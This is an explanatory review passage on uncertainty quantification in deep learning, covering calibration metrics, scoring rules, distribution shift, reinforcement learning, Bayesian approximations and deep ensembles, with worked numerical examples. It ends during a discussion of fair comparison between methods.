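# Uncertainty quantification in deep learning for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and its transfer to language models

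## What an uncertainty estimate is and how it is judged

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning attaches to a neural network's output a number, a distribution or a set of answers that indicates how far a user can trust that output. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to examples. Much of the work began with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Researchers have since applied many of the methods to language models. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning*, He and Jiang (2023) motivate the field with two practical examples. A doctor can take over a doubtful scan, and a driver can take the wheel in bad weather, if the system warns them in time.

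A classifier can label a photograph with 95% confidence and be wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) begins with this case, because the high confidence gives a person no reason to check the answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two such errors on test photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark with a thousand classes. The classifier EfficientNet wrongly labelled one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

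### From scores to probabilities

The 95% comes from the last step of the computation. For each class the network outputs a raw score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 5, 2 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" into probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. These probabilities are the predictive distribution for the picture, and the largest is the confidence. The formula does not account for how many training pictures resembled this one. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because only the differences between logits matter, which is why *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls softmax outputs a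 measure of relative confidence. Doubling every logit raises the top probability from 0.947 to 0.997 without changing the order of the classes.

Training tends to push the logits apart. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, traced the overconfidence of the networks of that time to this effect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had confidence well above its accuracy. In one training run the test error fell from 29% to 27% during the very stretch in which the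 log-likelihood on test images got worse. The network was buying accuracy with bad probabilities. (Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted after training, repairs much of the damage on familiar data.)

Softmax confidence can also be misleading far from the training data because of the network's geometry. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function plus a constant inside each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, the fastest-growing one exceeds the others by a widening margin, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far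 away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so images cannot lie arbitrarily far out and the theorem does not apply to them directly. A mild version of the effect still appears within the permitted range. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) reports an ImageNet picture on which a network's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when all pixel values shrank by 30%, and rose to 0.97 when they grew by 30%. Hein and colleagues also found that their classifier for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, where none of the ten answers could be right.

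### Noise in the data, ignorance in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a blurred handwritten digit may lie halfway between a 1 and a 7, and the image lacks the information to settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. A classifier that has seen only cats and dogs has this kind of uncertainty about a photograph of a hyena, even if the photograph is sharp. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of someone who is equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Looking the word up would remove only the second doubt.

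He and Jiang attribute aleatoric uncertainty to sensor error, overlapping classes, and experts who label the same image differently, as when radiologists draw different boundaries around one tumour. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to a poor choice of architecture, too few examples to determine the weights, and test inputs unlike the training set.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which features describe the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when each example is described by one feature, so collecting more examples would not separate them. Adding a second feature removes the overlap, so uncertainty that counted as aleatoric with one feature could be reduced by measuring another. Researchers still dispute how far aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the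 standard definition and the standard measure contradict each other, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for replacing the pair with measures derived from the decision at stake.

A single softmax output can express the doubt about the digit, by putting 0.5 on "1" and 0.5 on "7". It has no separate place for the doubt about the hyena. Bayesian statistics supplies one by treating the weights themselves as uncertain. Write $w$ for one complete setting of the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the probability distribution over weight settings after the training data have been taken into account. The prediction for an input $x$ is then

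$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

In other words, the prediction for $x$ is the average of the predictions from every possible setting of the weights, where settings that are more plausible given the data count for more. Ordinary training keeps only one setting.

Suppose two weight settings fit the cat and dog photographs equally well, but one gives the hyena a 0.98 probability of being a dog and the other gives it 0.02. The average is 0.5. For the blurred digit, both settings give "1" a probability of 0.5, so the average is again 0.5. The two settings' predictions differ only for the hyena, and this disagreement is the usual sign of epistemic uncertainty. As the training data grow without limit, the posterior narrows and, in the standard account that Gillis and Trappenberg give, the epistemic part vanishes. They also note that nobody can compute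 the integral for any but the simplest networks. Practical methods replace it with an average over a handful of weight settings, and differ mainly in how they find those settings.

Users usually want a single uncertainty score per input, whatever the method. Two common choices are one minus the highest class probability, and the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

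### Calibration

How good is such a number? One requirement is that it mean what it appears to mean. A model is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct, so that of 100 answers at 0.8 about 80 are right. Guo and colleagues write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set contains enough answers at exactly 0.8 to check this, so the usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

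$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence. An invented example with 1,000 images and three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
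| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.079, so confidence and accuracy differ by about 8 percentage points on average. With a single bin, the ECE for the same answers would fall to 0.071, the difference between average confidence over all 1,000 images (0.765) and accuracy (0.694). It falls because the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. This dependence on the bins is the main complaint against ECE. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that it makes the measure sensitive to small test sets.

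A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping its user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can achieve perfect calibration by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. Using average accuracy as the confidence for every answer has the same effect. Suppose two classifiers both get the same 800 of 1,000 images right. The "constant" classifier attaches a confidence of 0.80 to every answer. The "graded" classifier attaches 0.96 to 750 answers, of which 720 are right, and 0.32 to the other 250, of which 80 are right. Both have an ECE of exactly zero, but only the graded classifier's confidences help a user choose which answers to check.

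### Scoring rules, ranking and rejection

Proper scoring rules catch the difference. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Take an answer that is correct with probability $q$, attach a confidence $p$ to it, and charge the squared error between $p$ and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The expected charge is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

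The first term is zero only when $p = q$, so misstating the probability always raises the expected score. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated probability is correct. It shrinks when a model can separate answers that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong. Averaged over the 1,000 images, the constant classifier scores 0.160 and the graded one 0.083 (lower is better).

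The Brier score is based on the squared error. For a classifier with $K$ classes, the full version compares every probability with the truth, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - [y=k])^2$, where $[y=k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. If the cat in the earlier example was really a dog, the probabilities 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 would score 0.60. If it was a cat, they would score 0.002. The negative log-likelihood is also a proper scoring rule and is used for both training and testing. It is 3.06 for the same mistake and has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate the average. Ovadia and colleagues criticize the negative log-likelihood for emphasizing extreme probabilities and the Brier score for being insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

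Often an uncertainty score's exact value matters less than how it ranks cases. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, counting ties as half. A bad case can be a wrong answer or an out-of-distribution input, which is a kind of input absent from the training data. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the graded classifier, a random wrong answer has lower confidence than a random right answer 76.5% of the time and ties with it 22% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.765 + 0.22/2 = 0.875. The constant classifier gives every answer the same confidence, so every pair ties and its AUROC is 0.5.

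A user who can refuse some answers will care how much refusing them improves accuracy. The accuracy-rejection curve, which *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) calls the state of the art for comparing classifiers with a reject option, plots accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share accepted or rejected. If the graded classifier passes its 250 doubtful images to a person, its accuracy is 96% on the rest, compared with 80% on all the images. If the constant classifier passes on 250 images at random, its accuracy stays at about 80%.

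| | Constant | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error of the confidence | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| AUROC, wrong against right answers | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy after rejecting a quarter | about 80% | 96% |

A close relative, the risk-coverage curve, plots errors instead of accuracy. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the formula for its vertical axis, the selective risk:

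$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the system accepts the input. The denominator is the coverage. For the graded classifier at a coverage of 0.75, the risk is 0.03/0.75, or 4%. Researchers like to compress the whole curve into the area beneath it, and here some suspicion is in order. A more accurate classifier starts from fewer errors and can win on area with a poorer ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that subtracting the best area achievable, a popular correction, does not fully remove the influence of plain accuracy. Unbalanced classes cause a different distortion. If 95% of patients are healthy, a classifier that always answers "healthy" has an impressive curve and misses every sick one.

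Softmax confidence performs much better on ranking than the geometric argument suggests. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that it separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 across datasets and architectures, and that methods built for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They argue that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of these features, or to combine them oddly, so the signals reaching the last layer are weaker and the logits lie closer together. In their diagnostic experiments, failures came less from confidence growing with distance from the data than from the network mapping unfamiliar images onto the same internal representation as familiar ones.

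A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss most unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and the house numbers. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the detector also accepts 78% of the house numbers.

### When the data change

Showing pictures of house numbers to an animal classifier is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, the inputs change but the correct class is still one the model can predict, as when a photograph is blurred or foggy, or a hospital has bought a new scanner. The second form involves inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. Accuracy is meaningless for these inputs, so the most one can ask is that the model's uncertainty go up.

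A model can be called "robust" to distribution shift because it stays accurate when the data change, or because its uncertainty rises in step with its errors, so that a user can tell that accuracy has dropped. If fog in the images lowers both a classifier's accuracy and its average confidence from 90% to 60%, the classifier is robust only in the second sense.

Older evidence suggested that accuracy and calibration both worsen when images are corrupted. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 images. For an ordinary network, the median expected calibration error (ECE) over these corrupted sets was 0.127, and for the worst quarter it was 0.288 or more. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image classifiers are instead underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, a recent model, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet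 images with an ECE of 0.094, whereas the older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Heavier corruption lowered the recent models' accuracy, as expected, but it also lowered their ECE. On ImageNet-V2, a version of the benchmark with a real-world shift, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for recent models and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for older ones.

Hekler and colleagues observe that shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. If a model starts out underconfident, the two errors partly cancel before it becomes overconfident, so this result probably doesn't mean that the model detects the shift. The result also seems to depend on the kind of image. In four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers (two families of architecture), regardless of generation.

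Roschewitz and colleagues studied shifts that occur in practice, such as new scanners, different staining of tissue samples and photographs from other places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. But steps that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

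### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, unlike in image classification, the model's output affects the next input it receives. At each step an agent observes a state $s$ (the position of a robot, the screen of a game), chooses an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ now.

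The value function is the expected total of these discounted rewards, from a state or from an action in a state. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \,\bigr]$$

The value of an action, $Q$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Deep reinforcement learning commonly trains a network, the critic, to estimate $Q$. Suppose the critic's estimate for an action is 6. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the highest estimated action value is 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the training target is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, so training raises the estimate from 6 toward 8.2.

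The 8 in that sum is itself an estimate, so an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it. Taking the maximum adds to the error. If five actions are all truly worth 8 and the critic's estimates scatter around that value, the maximum picks the highest estimate, which is above 8.

Uncertainty can help here in two opposite ways. Let $u(s,a)$ be an estimate of how far off $Q(s,a)$ may be. Suppose a robot knows one corridor well, with a value of 8 and $u = 0.5$, and barely knows another, with a value of 7 and $u = 3$. If the robot is free to experiment, it makes sense to rank actions by $Q + u$. The unfamiliar corridor then scores 10 against 8.5, so the robot tries it and either finds a better route or corrects the estimate. Ranking by $Q - u$ is safer if a mistake could wreck the robot, or if it must learn from a fixed record of past behaviour with no new trials (offline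 reinforcement learning). The familiar corridor then scores 7.5 against 4. An overestimate is especially dangerous in the offline case because no trial will correct it.

The distinction between noise and ignorance matters for both exploration and caution. Once an agent has learned a slot machine's average payout from ten thousand pulls, it has nothing left to learn from pulling again, but the next result is still as unpredictable as the first. An agent that seeks out every kind of uncertainty could therefore keep pulling forever. A cautious agent may still have good reason to avoid the machine, because a run of bad luck loses the same amount whether or not the agent knew the odds.

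## Averaging over many networks: Bayesian approximations and ensembles

With a handful of weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_T$ standing in for the full posterior, the Bayesian average becomes:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

Most of the methods below train one network and then generate variations on it. Deep ensembles simply train several networks.

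### Variations on one network

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ whose shape training can adjust. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave every weight a Gaussian (a bell curve) with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where an ordinary network has a single number. They wanted $q$ to be as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero when the two distributions match. The posterior is unknown, so they minimized an expression that differs from this divergence only by a constant:

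$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\bigr]$$

The first term measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p(w)$, the distribution over weights that the designer assumes before training. The second is the ordinary training loss, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The loss keeps a weight's bell curve narrow if small changes to that weight would make the predictions much worse. If a weight has little effect on the predictions, the first term pulls its curve toward the prior.

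At each training step, the program draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution for every weight, computes the loss with $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to reduce the loss. A weight with $\mu = 0.40$ and $\sigma = 0.10$ takes the value 0.28 if the draw is $-1.2$. To make a prediction, the user draws $T$ sets of weights, runs the input through the network once with each set, and averages the outputs.

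The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained in the usual way. Training stops near a peak of the posterior, at weights $\hat{w}$, and near a peak the logarithm of a smooth function looks like an upside-down parabola:

$$\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\hat{w} \mid \mathcal{D}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat{w})^\top H\, (w - \hat{w})$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior and measures its curvature in each direction. The right-hand side is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. With a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5, so a flatter peak means more uncertainty about the weight. For a network with 25 million weights, $H$ would have 625 trillion entries, so practical versions simplify the matrix or apply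 the method only to the last layer.

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. Training steps stay large in the final stage, so the weights keep moving around a good solution without settling. The simplest version, described in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (2019), keeps a running average of each weight and of its square, which are used to compute the mean and variance of that weight's Gaussian. Suppose one weight passes through 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Its mean is 0.45 and the mean of its squares is 0.215, so its variance is $0.215 - 0.45^2 = 0.0125$ and its standard deviation is about 0.11. Predictions then use weights drawn at random from these Gaussians, as in the variational method.

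Monte Carlo dropout needs even less, because it works on any existing network trained with dropout. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random share of a network's units to zero for each example to reduce overfitting. Developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, ran each input through the network $T$ times with different units zeroed, and averaged the outputs. They proved that dropout training approximately minimizes a variational objective in which $q$ is a distribution over weight matrices with randomly zeroed columns.

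In one demonstration, they trained networks on the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict a value far beyond the end of the data. The standard network gave an absurd value with no sign of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout the value was still absurd, but the passes disagreed widely, so the user could at least see that the prediction was unreliable. One weakness, Gillis and Trappenberg note, is that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training restrains the network and how much uncertainty the method reports. A developer who tunes the rate for accuracy therefore also changes the uncertainty, perhaps without meaning to.

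### Several networks and their cost

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of $M$ networks trained on the same data with the same loss, each from different random initial weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods. A common choice is $M = 5$.

| Method | Training | Numbers to store | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
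| Ordinary network | 1 run | 1 per weight | 1 pass |
| Variational network | 1 run, usually slower | 2 per weight | $T$ passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run | 1 per weight | $T$ passes |
| Laplace | 1 run, then the curvature | 1 per weight, plus the curvature | $T$ passes, or 1 with an approximate formula |
| SWAG (simplest version) | 1 run with a special final stage | 2 per weight | $T$ passes |
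| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs | $M$ per weight | $M$ passes |

Ensembles take a lot of computation to train and a lot of storage, but they can need less computation than dropout at prediction time. In the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, the dropout network averaged its predictions over 128 passes per image and the ensemble over ten, although dropout gained little beyond five passes. Separate passes can also run in parallel on enough hardware, which saves time but not computation.

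### Why separate runs disagree more usefully

Averaging five identical networks achieves nothing. For squared error, the benefit of averaging networks that differ has an exact formula. Let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to some class, $\bar{p}$ the average over members, and $y$ the truth (1 if the class is right, 0 if not). Then

$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar{p})^2$$

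An ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose two networks assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The variance is 0.09, so the averaged prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16. More disagreement therefore reduces the ensemble's error, provided the members do not become less accurate. Adding random noise to a good network's weights also produces disagreement, but it raises the members' average error.

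Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured both sides of this trade-off. The training loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. Training moves downhill into a valley, and a different random start usually leads to a different valley. Variational networks, dropout, Laplace and SWAG all sample from around one solution. Fort and colleagues trained several networks from scratch, and also made variants of a single trained network by stepping in random directions, applying dropout, and sampling from two kinds of Gaussian fitted to weights from the end of training. For each variant, they recorded its accuracy and the share of images it classified differently from the original network.

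On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, separately trained networks disagreed more at a given accuracy than any of the four kinds of variant did. The gap was wider for harder datasets and stronger networks. The variants could be far from the original network in weight space and still make nearly the same predictions.

The difference was large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence of five predictions, which measures how far they lie from their average and is zero if they all agree. The divergence was 0.384 for five separate runs, 0.153 for five checkpoints from one run, and 0.034 for draws from a Gaussian that treats each weight independently, much like the simplest SWAG. Averaging doesn't reduce overconfidence if all five predictions are overconfident in the same wrong answer.

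The variational objective encourages this narrowness because the divergence $\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p]$ becomes very large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none. A single Gaussian stretched over two valleys would also cover the ridge between them, so the best $q$ usually lies inside one valley. Sampling around a solution can still help. Fort and colleagues found that sampling around each member of an ensemble improved on the plain ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg report that MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian to each of several separately trained networks, closes much of the gap between SWAG and deep ensembles.

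One known flaw in the valley picture is that some of the valleys connect. Fort and colleagues, following earlier work, joined pairs of solutions by curved paths along which the training loss stayed low but the predictions changed. A sampler run for long enough to follow these paths might therefore find varied solutions from a single start.

### What a near-exact posterior does

The poor performance of approximate Bayesian networks could mean that the approximations are bad, or that the posterior itself is. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to find out which by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a compute-intensive sampling method. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface that is low where the posterior is high. The program gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many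 small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run. Each step needs the gradient of the loss over the entire training set.

For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, one sample took 70,248 such steps. The team ran three chains on 512 specialized chips and kept 720 samples, using as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They presented this as a measuring tool and did not propose it for practical use. In the table below, CIFAR-10-C is the corrupted version of the test set.

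| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | Same answer as HMC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (one chain against the others) |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Variational network | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) is related to HMC but takes less computation, and it works by adding noise to ordinary training steps. On clean images, HMC's near-exact average beat even an ensemble of 50 networks, so Bayesian averaging was sound there. The deep ensemble also matched HMC more closely than the variational network did, although people usually call only the variational network Bayesian.

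On corrupted images of familiar classes, HMC's accuracy dropped to the level of a single ordinary network, six points below the ensemble. Some more refined variants of SGLD matched HMC's predictions more closely than plain SGLD did but, like HMC, were less robust. HMC could still recognize unfamiliar images. Its confidence separated CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble.

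Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found one reason Bayesian averaging can fail when test images differ from training images. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The training data therefore carry no information about the weights attached to those pixels, and the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. Every posterior sample has random weights there, which do no harm until fog or sensor noise brightens the corners of a test image. The random weights then feed noise into the network. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes these weights toward zero, so the network ignores the corners. The same penalty protects each member of a deep ensemble.

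The problem extends beyond black corners to neighbouring pixels that always have equal values. The data determine the sum of the two pixels' weights but not the difference, so any noise that makes the pixels unequal lets this random difference affect the output. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average scored 44% and a single ordinary network 69%, although HMC was more than five points better on clean images. On foggy or brightened MNIST digits, one of the Bayesian networks fell to chance accuracy, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

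This is correct Bayesian reasoning from a poor prior. The training images do not determine what a bright corner means, and under a standard prior, large weights on those pixels are plausible. The 2021 paper therefore proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary, which improved accuracy under distribution shift.

No test can show that the sampler used for the near-exact posterior visited all the important regions. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence check, but some individual weights clearly failed it. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyzed the published samples and found that the chains differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions, which suggests that they were exploring different regions. The exact corruption scores are therefore somewhat uncertain.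 The black-corner argument doesn't depend on the sampler, because it rests on a proof.

### The 2019 comparison under corruption

A study by Ovadia and colleagues established the reputation of deep ensembles. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet, then tested them on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which each contain 80 corrupted test sets, one for every type and severity of corruption. They compared an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational network, an ensemble of ten networks, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. Full variational inference was too difficult to get working on ImageNet.

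The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
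| Variational network | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration worsened for every method as corruption became more severe. The methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild corruption, but the ensemble had lower error than the others under heavier corruption. Temperature scaling did well under mild corruption, then deteriorated quickly because its single temperature was fitted on clean images. Ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift. Increasing the ensemble to 50 members still helped, but five members gave most of the benefit.

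ECE makes some methods look better here than they are. On ImageNet, dropout's median ECE was less than half the ordinary network's, which means its confidence matched its accuracy better. But its median Brier score, summed over the classes, was slightly worse (0.754 against 0.733), so its predictions as a whole were no more informative.

The ranking didn't hold on every dataset either. On shifted MNIST digits, the variational network performed best. On a dataset of advertising clicks, dropout did better than the ensemble once the shift became severe. Every method did poorly on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, where even the best was right less than 65% of the time on answers with at least 90% confidence.

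These results come from the networks of 2019, which were overconfident. Averaging predictions can only lower confidence below the networks' average or leave it unchanged. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and the third prefers "dog" at 0.6, their average confidence is 0.8, but the averaged prediction gives "cat" only 0.73. This reduction helps correct overconfidence, but Hekler and colleagues found that recent classifiers such as ConvNeXt are underconfident on familiar data. Averaging should make their calibration on that data worse unless someone rescales the result.

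Hofman, Damke and colleagues' *probly* benchmark (2026) again used a 50-layer network on ImageNet, but compared a wider range of methods. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at declining images it would probably get wrong, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at spotting pictures of a very different kind, such as close-ups of textures. This agrees with Fort and colleagues' measurements, in which separate runs diverged widely on unfamiliar images.

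The benchmark doesn't settle how ensembles fare with the large pretrained models that developers now use for vision. Such a model is too expensive to train five times, so a developer would more likely fine-tune five copies of one. Those copies share a starting point, whereas Fort and colleagues found the different starting points to be the main source of disagreement, ahead of the random order of the training examples. Their result therefore can't simply carry over. (The same difficulty faces ensembles of adapters for language models.)

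### Comparing fairly

Much of the ensemble's advantage may have nothing to do with disagreement among its networks, for two reasons. The first is calibration. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Ashukha and colleagues argued in 2020 that common measures on familiar data overstate the gains from ensembles unless every method is calibrated before the comparison. If an ensemble helps mostly by reducing overconfidence, a single fitted constant could do the same with very little computation.

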